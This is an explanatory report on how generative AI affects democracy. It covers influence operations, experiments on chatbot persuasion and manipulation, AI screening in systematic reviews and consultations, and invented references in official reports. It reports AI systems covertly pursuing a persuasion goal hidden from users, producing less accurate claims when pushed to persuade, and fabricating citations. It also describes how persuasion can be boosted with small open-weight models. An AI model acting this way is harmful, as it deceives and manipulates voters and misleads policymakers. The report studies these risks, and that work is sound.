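# How AI systems could be used to disrupt democracies and target individuals, and what responsible use requires

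## Which abilities of generative AI are both useful and open to misuse?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, after training on large amounts of existing material. Earlier AI mostly recognised patterns or made predictions, such as which card payments looked fraudulent. *GenAI Against Humanity* (Ferrara, 2024) identifies the creation of new content as the break with that tradition. This matters for politics because politics happens mostly in words. Candidates explain themselves, interest groups lobby, legislators draft bills, and citizens argue at town halls. Software that writes and talks fluently at almost no cost can affect all of these activities.

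### Models, agents and open weights

A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model that works with text. In a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, it writes the replies. Developers train the model rather than write its rules by hand. They run text through a network of simple calculating units and, whenever the output is wrong, adjust the strengths of the connections between the units, which are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and acquires a broad stock of information. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. They also train it at this stage to refuse harmful requests.

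An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or social media accounts. If asked for a leaflet, a chatbot would only write it, while an agent built on the same model could also look up the recipients, write a version for each, send them all and log who answered.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter without its maker's supervision. This benefits researchers and small firms that could not afford to train such a model. But the maker cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. These models are also strong enough to matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what models can do, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the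 gap at 93 days on 3 December. So when a company blocks some use of its newest model, a model of similar strength that nobody can supervise is probably three or four months away.

### Four abilities

Useful and harmful applications of generative AI often rely on the same ability, and sometimes on the same request. Summarizing large amounts of text is one example. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which researchers trained an LLM to draft statements that a group could endorse, based on opinions each member had written privately. Participants preferred these drafts to ones written by people, and the group's positions moved closer together. Newer models might be able to summarize the views of thousands of people, which would let a government take in a whole public consultation. Covert campaigns also need summaries.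 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a user who made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France and other countries, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarize the channels' posts in Russian. Taken alone, that request is no different from a press office's routine media monitoring.

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections, which makes tailored conversation different from mass mailing. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 2,190 people in which three exchanges with a chatbot cut belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Sustained conversation is also useful to fraudsters. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams, in which someone feigns affection online to get money. Summerfield and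 colleagues cite a study that used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails tailored to individual members of the British Parliament.

Generative AI can also imitate a type of person or a particular individual. An LLM will adopt the opinions of a Republican or a Democrat when a user asks it to. Researchers have used imitation in a pilot on food allocation, where software modelled the judgment of the people concerned and voted on their behalf, though Summerfield and colleagues call such stand-ins controversial where the stakes are high. Imitation can also be used to deceive. An automated phone call using a copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Making such a fake takes a short recording and a few dollars. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to support an influencer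 who criticised the United States. In studies that Bengio and colleagues collected, people mistook text from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a human's 77% of the time after five minutes of conversation, and mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. The text figure would probably be higher for newer models.

The remaining ability is inferring facts about people from scattered data. Summerfield and colleagues report that an LLM can guess someone's politics from a single tweet. Pollsters can use this ability to estimate voting intentions from social media, with results that match or beat professional forecasters' statistical models. Others can misuse it to single out one person. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a test email that an LLM wrote from an AI-written profile of its target. The email praised the target's recent paper, proposed a research collaboration and supplied a link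 with a deadline. Unlike conversation, inference does not require the target to take part, and the target may never find out.

Taken separately, little of this is new. Parties have long had pollsters and canvassers, and fraudsters have always imitated other people's voices. In 2024 Summerfield and colleagues judged that LLMs had changed political messaging mainly by lowering its cost, since they wrote roughly as well as humans but far faster and more cheaply. Agents extend the saving from writing to the whole operation. The people running the accounts with invented personas also used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins and managed the accounts' interactions across several platforms.

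### What a democracy needs

In a democracy, the people hold political power and exercise it mostly by voting for representatives. For that power to mean much, citizens must be able to inform themselves, elections and consultations must record the views of real people who are entitled to take part, and people must be able to speak, report and stand for office without reprisal. Summerfield and colleagues sort AI's effects on democracy into epistemic, material and foundational ones, and find both opportunities and threats in each class.

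Epistemic effects are those on citizens' ability to make informed choices about representatives and policies. Fakes can deceive people, and once people know that any recording might be fake, they also start to doubt genuine ones, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". AI might help by checking facts, although the early evidence was less encouraging than it looked. ChatGPT agreed with human fact-checkers on about 70% of more than 20,000 news items, but it did equally well on events after its training data ended. It had no data on those events, so it must have been rating how plausible the claims sounded.

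The material effects of generative AI are those on voter rolls, polling stations, and the drafting and delivery of policy. Activists in the United States have used a tool called EagleAI to challenge voter registrations in bulk on thin evidence. If they file enough challenges just before the review deadline, officials have no time to overturn the bad ones. The British government launched a chatbot that answers questions about its web pages, including questions about upcoming elections.

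Foundational effects alter the principles that democracy rests on, such as accountability and the dispersal of power, and are slower and harder to measure. In one early sign, an airline whose chatbot had given a customer wrong advice tried to treat the chatbot as a legal entity responsible for its own decisions, and a government ministry could try the same excuse.

The classes overlap, most clearly in threats to freedom of speech. Summerfield and colleagues discuss online abuse of candidates and journalists as a material effect, and state surveillance and oppression as a foundational one, but a single campaign can involve both. Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* that in February 2026 OpenAI described what it believed was a large, sustained effort by Chinese law enforcement to suppress dissent, after a user had asked ChatGPT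 to edit status reports on covert operations. Silencing a critic is also an epistemic harm, because everyone else loses a source of information. The classes are still useful for identifying what a given misuse damages. The journal version, *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (2025), keeps them but refers to "educated and competent" choices instead of informed ones.

### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

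Campaigns exist to change people's minds, and trying to do so is not in itself a threat to democracy. Much depends on the method. Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation changes their mind or behaviour by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. Not every source uses the terms this way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses persuasion as the umbrella term, calls the honest kind "rational persuasion" and treats manipulation as the harmful kind. Its cues for identifying manipulation include appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and invented urgency. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that manipulation often works covertly, by hiding the influencer's aims.

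An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour. It is covert when it hides who is behind it, whether or not its content is true. The deception in the Russian campaign was largely about who was speaking. The campaign promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles that the institute's website credited to experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some of them genuine scholarship under the wrong name.

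One of the chatbots that Akbulut and colleagues tested is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. They gave it a hidden goal, to talk people into supporting or opposing a policy, and told it not to invent facts or deceive. Users could inspect each argument it offered, which suggests persuasion. But *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) counts it as manipulation when a system covertly pursues an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. The chatbot used a manipulative cue in 8.8% of its replies, against 30.3% for a version told to manipulate, yet on public policy the researchers found no significant difference between the two in how often people changed their views or agreed to act on them. Perhaps one-sided argument accounts for most of the effect and manipulative cues add little. It still seems wrong to call the hidden-goal version plain persuasion, because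 people can't weigh reasons the chatbot leaves out, and someone who takes it for a neutral guide won't look for them. If the chatbot's operator disclosed the goal at the start, the same conversation would be ordinary advocacy.

### Ability, attempt and harm

Claims about how AI affects opinion rest mainly on randomised experiments. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk to a chatbot for at least five exchanges or to join a control group that read information cards. Afterwards, everyone rated their view again. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a political chatbot may already be wavering, whereas randomly assigned groups differ, on average, only in what the researchers gave them.

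If the chatbot group moves from 50 to 62 and the control group from 50 to 53, the effect is 9 percentage points, because 3 of the 12 points would have happened anyway. Likewise, if 40% of one group and 31% of the other sign a petition, the difference is 9 percentage points. A change in points is different from a percent change, and confusing them can make one result look like two. For the conspiracy experiment, Bengio and colleagues report a fall of 16.5 points, while Summerfield and colleagues report a reduction of up to 20%. Both can be right, because someone who starts at 82 on the scale and loses 16.5 points has lost about a fifth of their belief.

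What the control group gets also matters. The cards in the DeepMind study argued for one side, so the chatbot was being compared with one-sided written material, which was sometimes more effective. On health questions, the chatbot with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already leaned towards.

An experiment like this can show that an AI system has an ability, but not whether anyone will use it the same way outside the laboratory, or whether it will work there on people who aren't being paid for their attention. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a sequence from capability to impact, which can stop at any step: developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. In their election example,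 the harmful use is making fake media, the initial harm is that voters come to believe something false, and the wider impact might be disenfranchisement or political instability.

ChatGPT can clearly write a plausible LinkedIn post, and the banned accounts are solid evidence that the Burke Institute campaign tried to misuse it. Evidence of harm is much thinner. Typical posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI also found that a Chinese operation that criticised the construction of data centres in the United States had no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. These findings have limits. Views and followers measure how many people a campaign may have reached, not how many believed it. OpenAI can observe ChatGPT accounts, but not an operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The effect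 on an election is also hard to measure, because each election happens once and there is no control group of voters who weren't exposed to the campaign.

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, called real-world manipulation with AI "documented but not yet widespread". They based this partly on the finding that only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated, though that share excludes AI content that nobody recognised. Harm is easier to count where victims can report it. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent, but people could report only the images they knew about.

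## How can AI help with scientific decisions, and where does it fail?

The UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a public consultation that ran from March to May, considered whether to ban under-16s from social media. For a decision like this, officials look for research on what social media does to teenagers, estimate how families would react to a ban, read the public's replies, and try to find a version that people who disagree can accept. AI can do part of each task. The government's *Summary of evidence* confirms that officials used it to sort the public's replies. For the other tasks, the best tests of AI come mostly from medicine and economics, but the proposed ban is a useful case for working out what the error rates in those tests would mean.

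### Finding the studies

A systematic review summarizes all the research on a question that meets criteria set in advance. Reviewers search databases, screen titles and abstracts, read the remaining studies in full and extract the results. If the studies are similar enough, reviewers combine the results into a weighted average, called a meta-analysis. The sensitivity of a screener, human or AI, is the share of relevant studies it keeps, and its specificity is the share of irrelevant studies it excludes.

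Suppose a search on social media and teenage anxiety returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. A screener with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 92.5% keeps 95 of the 100, along with about 740 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones. Someone then has about 840 abstracts to read instead of 10,000, but five relevant studies are lost. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* measured similar rates, 96.9% and 92.5%, on 108 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in medicine. Some relevant studies were missed before screening began, because the AI-assisted search found 95% of them on average.

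People also miss relevant studies, often more than AI does. Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared an LLM-based system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five reviews. The system correctly identified 96.7% of the relevant studies and the researchers 81.7%, and the two were almost equally accurate at excluding irrelevant ones. At those rates, the researchers would miss 18 of the 100 studies on teenage anxiety, and otto-SR would miss three.

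Other tests had much worse results. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports sensitivities of 67.5% and 80% for two open-weight Llama models. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 Cochrane reviews by how likely each was to qualify. The top 15% contained only 79.4% of the main publications included in the reviews, and the lowest-ranked of these publications fell below 89% of all the abstracts. The gap probably comes partly from the model and partly from the task, since ranking thousands of abstracts against one another may be harder for an LLM than judging each one against fixed criteria. A team can't assume that a score from another review will hold for its own.

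Cochrane is now testing two commercial tools in ongoing reviews and planned to have results in late 2026. According to slides published by the US National Academies, the team stops if a tool's measured sensitivity in screening falls below 80%, or if even the upper end of the margin of error is below 95%.

### Which five?

Losing five studies out of 100 may do no harm at all. If the five are typical, the average barely moves.

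But studies don't count equally in a meta-analysis, because large and precise ones get more weight. Researchers put results on a common scale by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ (for the height of adult men it is about 7 centimetres). Suppose the five lost studies are large, carry 40% of the total weight, and found that social media raises anxiety by 0.05 standard deviations, while the other 95 found 0.20. The average effect would be 0.14 with all the studies and 0.20 without the five, which is over 40% too high. If the five were instead the only studies of an actual ban, losing them might not change the average effect of social media on anxiety, but ministers would have no evidence on whether banning it helps.

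The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* used a fixed set of rules instead of two human readers for its first pass over 1,743 records. A second, independent procedure gave different results for 250 of them. The reviewers checked those 250 and recovered three eligible studies, two of which are among the more consequential in the review.

AI may also miss some kinds of result more often than others. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* found that AI extracted data less completely from studies with many subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. This happens during extraction, after screening, but could distort a review in the same way. If findings of "no clear effect" are missed more often than others, the average will shift towards the conclusion that social media does harm.

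Errors add up when one system does every step of an analysis. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an agent that carries out a meta-analysis from search to final estimate. The agent found 71.4% of the studies in a published human-made analysis, and its pooled effect differed from the published one by 0.12 on a scale close to standard deviations. *AutoSynthesis* treats this as a close match. I would be more cautious in social policy, where 0.12 can be most of a program's effect.

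The error came mainly from studies the agent never retrieved, and much less from its statistics. Drafting is another weak point. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on two questions about liver disease, and the models screened well but drafted the review poorly.

### Predicting how people would respond

Ministers could ask an LLM to forecast how British families would react to a law that doesn't exist yet, which even a perfect review can't establish. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave LLMs without web access the plans that economists register before they run a trial. She compared the LLMs' forecasts with results first published after each model's training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on those results.

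The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers, and half of its forecasts fell within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. If teenagers' daily time on social media had a standard deviation of 100 minutes, that would be an error of about five minutes. Most effects in these trials are small, so simply predicting the average effect from the other papers also did fairly well, with a median error of 0.082 standard deviations. The models' uncertainty estimates were also good. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time.

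Only 1,459 of Vivalt's initial 14,103 questions made it into the main analysis, and well-described trials may be the easiest to forecast. The sample includes a study of school phone bans, but nearly all the other papers report randomised trials. A national ban works differently because teenagers use a platform largely because their friends do. If everyone leaves together, the effect could be much larger than in any trial that removed a few of them. Good forecasts of ordinary trials are therefore weak evidence about how well the effects of a national ban can be forecast.

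AI may also be less reliable when social norms are involved. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model to predict the results of 276 economics experiments. It was 78% accurate overall but did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from published literature, so the model may have seen some of the results in training.

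The other option is to have the LLM answer as members of the public. A researcher describes a mother of two in Leeds, asks the model for her opinion of the ban, and repeats this with a thousand other invented people. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4, playing the participants, recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction means that an effect differs between groups or conditions, for instance if a ban helped 13-year-olds but did nothing for 15-year-olds. Ministers would need that kind of result to choose an age limit.

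Better models may not fix this. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested ten LLMs and found that their answers piled up at two extremes, while human answers cluster around one value, and that larger models were not reliably closer to people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a study which found that training a model to be a useful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, more so with each generation. Vivalt's newer models, by contrast, tended to forecast better. Predicting a crowd's average behavior and imitating its members seem to be separate skills, so a government that wants predictions shouldn't rely on tests of imitation.

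Hullman and Broska (2026) describe a common shortcut, in which researchers show that an LLM reproduces human results in one setting and then treat it as interchangeable with people in a related one. For the ban, officials could use simulated parents to find confusing questions before a real survey, but the simulated answers can't replace the survey. Anyone who passes those answers off as real is faking public opinion.

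### Sorting the public's replies

The consultation drew more than 70,000 responses, according to TechRound. Officials analysed the open-ended answers with Consult, a tool the government built. It proposes a list of themes for each question and assigns every response to one or more of them. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that the government runs about 500 consultations a year and spends £20 million on this kind of sorting, or roughly £40,000 per consultation. Initial tests suggested that Consult would sort the responses for a four-hundredth of the cost.

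The tool's first live test was a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) report in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* that it had an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines the share of the tool's labels that reviewers accepted with the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. If both shares were 0.76, about one in four of the tool's labels would be wrong, and it would have missed about one in four of the reviewers' labels. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Yet the tool ranked the themes from most to least common in nearly the same order as the reviewers did, presumably because many of its errors cancelled out.

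People also disagree about what a response means. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits, and Consult's labels matched the reviewers' labels better than the reviewers' labels matched each other. So a score of 0.76 may be close to what a second human reader would get.

A ranking of themes is still the wrong test for part of a consultation's purpose, which is to turn up problems that officials hadn't thought of. Consultations are better at this than at measuring what the country thinks, because the people who reply choose to do so. The government had the polling firm Savanta survey parents and young people separately. A charity might explain in its reply that a particular age check would lock out children in care. If Consult files that reply under "privacy concerns", the ranking doesn't change, but the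 warning may be lost, as the five studies were, before it reaches the person drafting the law.

The errors may also affect some people more than others. Computer Weekly quotes a warning from the evaluation of a similar tool at the Department for Transport that an LLM may do worse on replies in poor English or slang. Human readers could catch some of these mistakes, but DSIT announced in *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that officials would no longer read every response to major consultations, though they would always review the themes. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) page describes plans for a rollout across government in 2027. By then, campaigners will be able to submit thousands of AI-written replies.

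The government has since decided on a ban. DSIT's *Growing up online* (2026) cites the support of nine in ten parents. That figure appears to be a count of tick-box answers, so it would not depend on an LLM. The open-ended replies matter more for details such as which platforms to include and how to check ages.

### Finding common ground

Sorting replies shows where people disagree but doesn't bring them together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system designed to do that, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. An LLM drafts several statements from the private opinions of a small group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the draft that would win a vote based on those rankings. The members then criticise the winning draft,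 and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together afterwards, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority. A virtual citizens' assembly, with members chosen to reflect the British population, produced similar results.

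A preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. More seriously, the system looks for wording that people will endorse and does not check facts. A group of parents who all overestimate the harm of social media could end up with a fair, well-written statement based on that mistake. The method therefore seems better suited to disagreements about values, such as how much freedom a 15-year-old should have, than to those about evidence.

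### Invented references

An LLM produces text that resembles its training data. References are easy to imitate because they need only a plausible title, a real researcher's name and a suitable journal, so an LLM can cite a study that doesn't exist.

In May 2025, a US commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the studies the report cited did not appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent mental health credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it. *The Washington Post* then found that some of the references contained markers that OpenAI's software leaves behind. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The commission corrected the report and published a policy strategy in September.

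The Australian case is clearer, because the firm admitted using AI. The consultancy Deloitte charged about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

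Errors like these get into policy because the minister relies on the department, which relies on a consultant, who relied on a chatbot. Once the report is published, other documents can cite it as an official source, and they may not be updated if the report is later corrected. The Australian department's reassurance that the recommendations stayed the same is weak, because if they didn't change when some of their sources were removed, those sources probably did little to support them.

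Invented references are easy to catch because anyone can look them up, but looking up a reference won't reveal that a real study has been cited for something it did not find. NOTUS also found examples of this in the MAHA report, though people were misreading studies long before chatbots existed.

### Checked AI against overworked people

Without AI, a review is often done by a tired researcher with a deadline, or not done at all. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared data extraction done entirely by people with extraction by an LLM whose output a person checked, across six ongoing reviews. The AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human-only method 89.0%, with major errors in 2.5% and 2.7% of cases. AI assistance also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The models were versions of Claude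 from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

Speed also matters, because a review that takes a year may arrive after the decision. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao reports that otto-SR redid 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that would have taken people about 12 working years. Two people then checked every discrepancy. In the checked results, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it. Doctors had been relying on out-of-date or incomplete conclusions from those three reviews.

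The value of a human check depends heavily on what the person checks. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, 99.2% of what the checked method extracted was correct, but it missed about a tenth of what it should have found. A checker can easily see a wrong number but has nothing to look at when one is missing. The five studies lost from the 10,000 abstracts are hard to find for the same reason, as they lie among some 9,160 rejects. Someone who rereads 500 of those at random has only about a one-in-four chance of finding any of the five. Adding a second, independent screener and having people settle the disagreements, as in the mammography review, is a better use of the time.

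### How far should an institution go?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has to consider more than accuracy when deciding whether to use AI. Its last assessment took more than 700 authors and ran to around 8,000 pages, so the work is an obvious candidate for automation. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), who all have roles in the current assessment, identify three choices: whether to use AI to find literature, to assess it, and to explain the results.

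They argue that the IPCC's value lies partly in its process. Hundreds of scientists reach a shared understanding, governments approve the summary by consensus, and negotiators then rarely dispute it. An AI-written report could be just as accurate but not as widely accepted. But without AI, authors would have to cope with a growing literature by hand, and researchers who are not native English speakers would lose a tool that could help them take part. In one survey, these researchers needed 91% more time to read a paper.

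The four scenarios differ in how much people trust AI and how much of the work it does. If AI agents become routine, authors' work becomes managing and checking software. If the public comes to trust AI more than experts, interest groups can produce rival "shadow" assessments from the same studies. If scientists stay wary, the IPCC may restrict tools that its overloaded authors need. And if the public turns against AI, any use of it could discredit the report.

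Buck and colleagues expect the IPCC to settle somewhere between a ban and a mandate. They find it especially hard to decide whether the IPCC should offer an official chatbot. If it doesn't, outside chatbots will interpret the report in their own ways, but an official one might still give two officials different answers to the same question about melting permafrost. A chatbot that only reproduced approved paragraphs would reduce this risk, though it would be little more than a search engine. A comprehensive AI policy would need the consensus of the IPCC's member governments.

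## Can chatbots change how people vote?

In experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot arguing for a candidate changed which candidate people said they would vote for, by 2 or 3 percentage points in the United States and by 6 to 10 in Canada and Poland. Effects of that size would decide many close elections if every voter had such a conversation, but most never will. The experiments can't show how many voters would choose to, because the researchers paid people to take part.

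### Voting intentions in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with an AI model. Over three rounds of messages, the model argued for Kamala Harris with some participants and for Donald Trump with the others. The researchers instructed it to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

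Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimate that political advertising moves vote choice by less than one point. Participants also said whom they would vote for if the election were that day. People who had talked with the pro-Harris model were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump model, who were 2.2 points more likely to choose Trump. The differences were larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and in Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki).

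These figures overstate what one campaign could gain alone, because each compares two groups that chatbots were pushing in opposite directions. Compared with their answers before the conversation, Americans became 2.1 points more likely to choose Harris after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot, and 1.4 points more likely to choose Trump after talking with a pro-Trump one. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. A party whose rivals have no chatbot should expect gains closer to these smaller numbers.

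Americans probably moved less because nearly all of them already had a firm opinion of Trump. The same team found much larger effects on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. PsyPost reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. Local races and ballot measures may therefore be easier targets than presidential elections, and fewer votes can swing them.

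The chatbots also affected how likely people said they were to vote. Among Trump supporters, those who had talked with the pro-Trump model put their chance of voting 2.2 points higher than those who had talked with the pro-Harris one, and the figure for Harris supporters was almost the same. Most participants had already said they were 100% certain to vote, and among the rest the effects were 4.0 and 5.2 points. The Canadian experiment found no significant overall effect on turnout, and the Polish one found an effect only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

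### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Lin and colleagues also tested a chatbot that had to argue without facts or evidence. Its persuasive power fell by more than half, according to PsyPost. The drop was less consistent for voting intentions. Poilievre's gain of 9.8 points shrank by 6.9 points, but there was no significant change for Carney or either Polish candidate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes directly in a much larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with a model that argued for it, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. They found that a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and that talking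 with the same model moved them 3.6 points further.

The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies at random. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and sympathetic listening.

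The team then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. "Nurses' pay has fallen since 2010" would count, but "nurses deserve better" would not. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the chatbot versions they tested, differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

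The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change to the model | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, at the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

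To choose between drafts, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the largest model, or permission from the company that makes it.

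### Personalisation adds little

Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal data to tailor arguments to each person, a common fear about AI and voters, made models only slightly more persuasive. They tested three methods: putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with people's demographics and politics, and using the same data to choose between drafts. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

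Other experiments mostly had similar results. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in Polish voting intentions between a personalised chatbot and one without personal information. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In an earlier study, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), participants did give higher persuasiveness scores to AI-written messages that matched their political ideology, but high scores rarely go together with a change of mind.

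Even an unpersonalised chatbot adapts to the person it is talking to, because it responds to what they say. The experiments measured only what a file of personal data adds to this adaptation. Personal data could still be valuable for other purposes, such as deciding which voters to contact.

### A challenge to the information theory

Some models may not persuade mainly through facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, using the same instruction to rely heavily on facts as Hackenburg and colleagues. Overall, this instruction worked no better than simply asking the models to persuade. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

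They also had an LLM rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no significant association with attitude change. Urging the person to take a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. These are only correlations, and the causation could be reversed, since a chatbot may suggest a phone call once someone already seems to agree.

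The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the teams measured different things. A conversation can contain many checkable claims without naming a source. Newer models may also use plenty of facts without being told to, so the instruction would add less. The number of claims still looks like the best general explanation, but a campaign can't assume that the same instruction will work on every model.

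### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that its ratings were reliable. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Claims tended to be less accurate in the conditions where chatbots were more persuasive. For example, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

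The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every effective method would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

False claims don't seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. More likely, the inaccuracies appear because a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, a campaign could insist on accuracy and lose little persuasive power, but it would have to choose to, because listeners won't force it. In a later experiment, people's sense that their conversation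 partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

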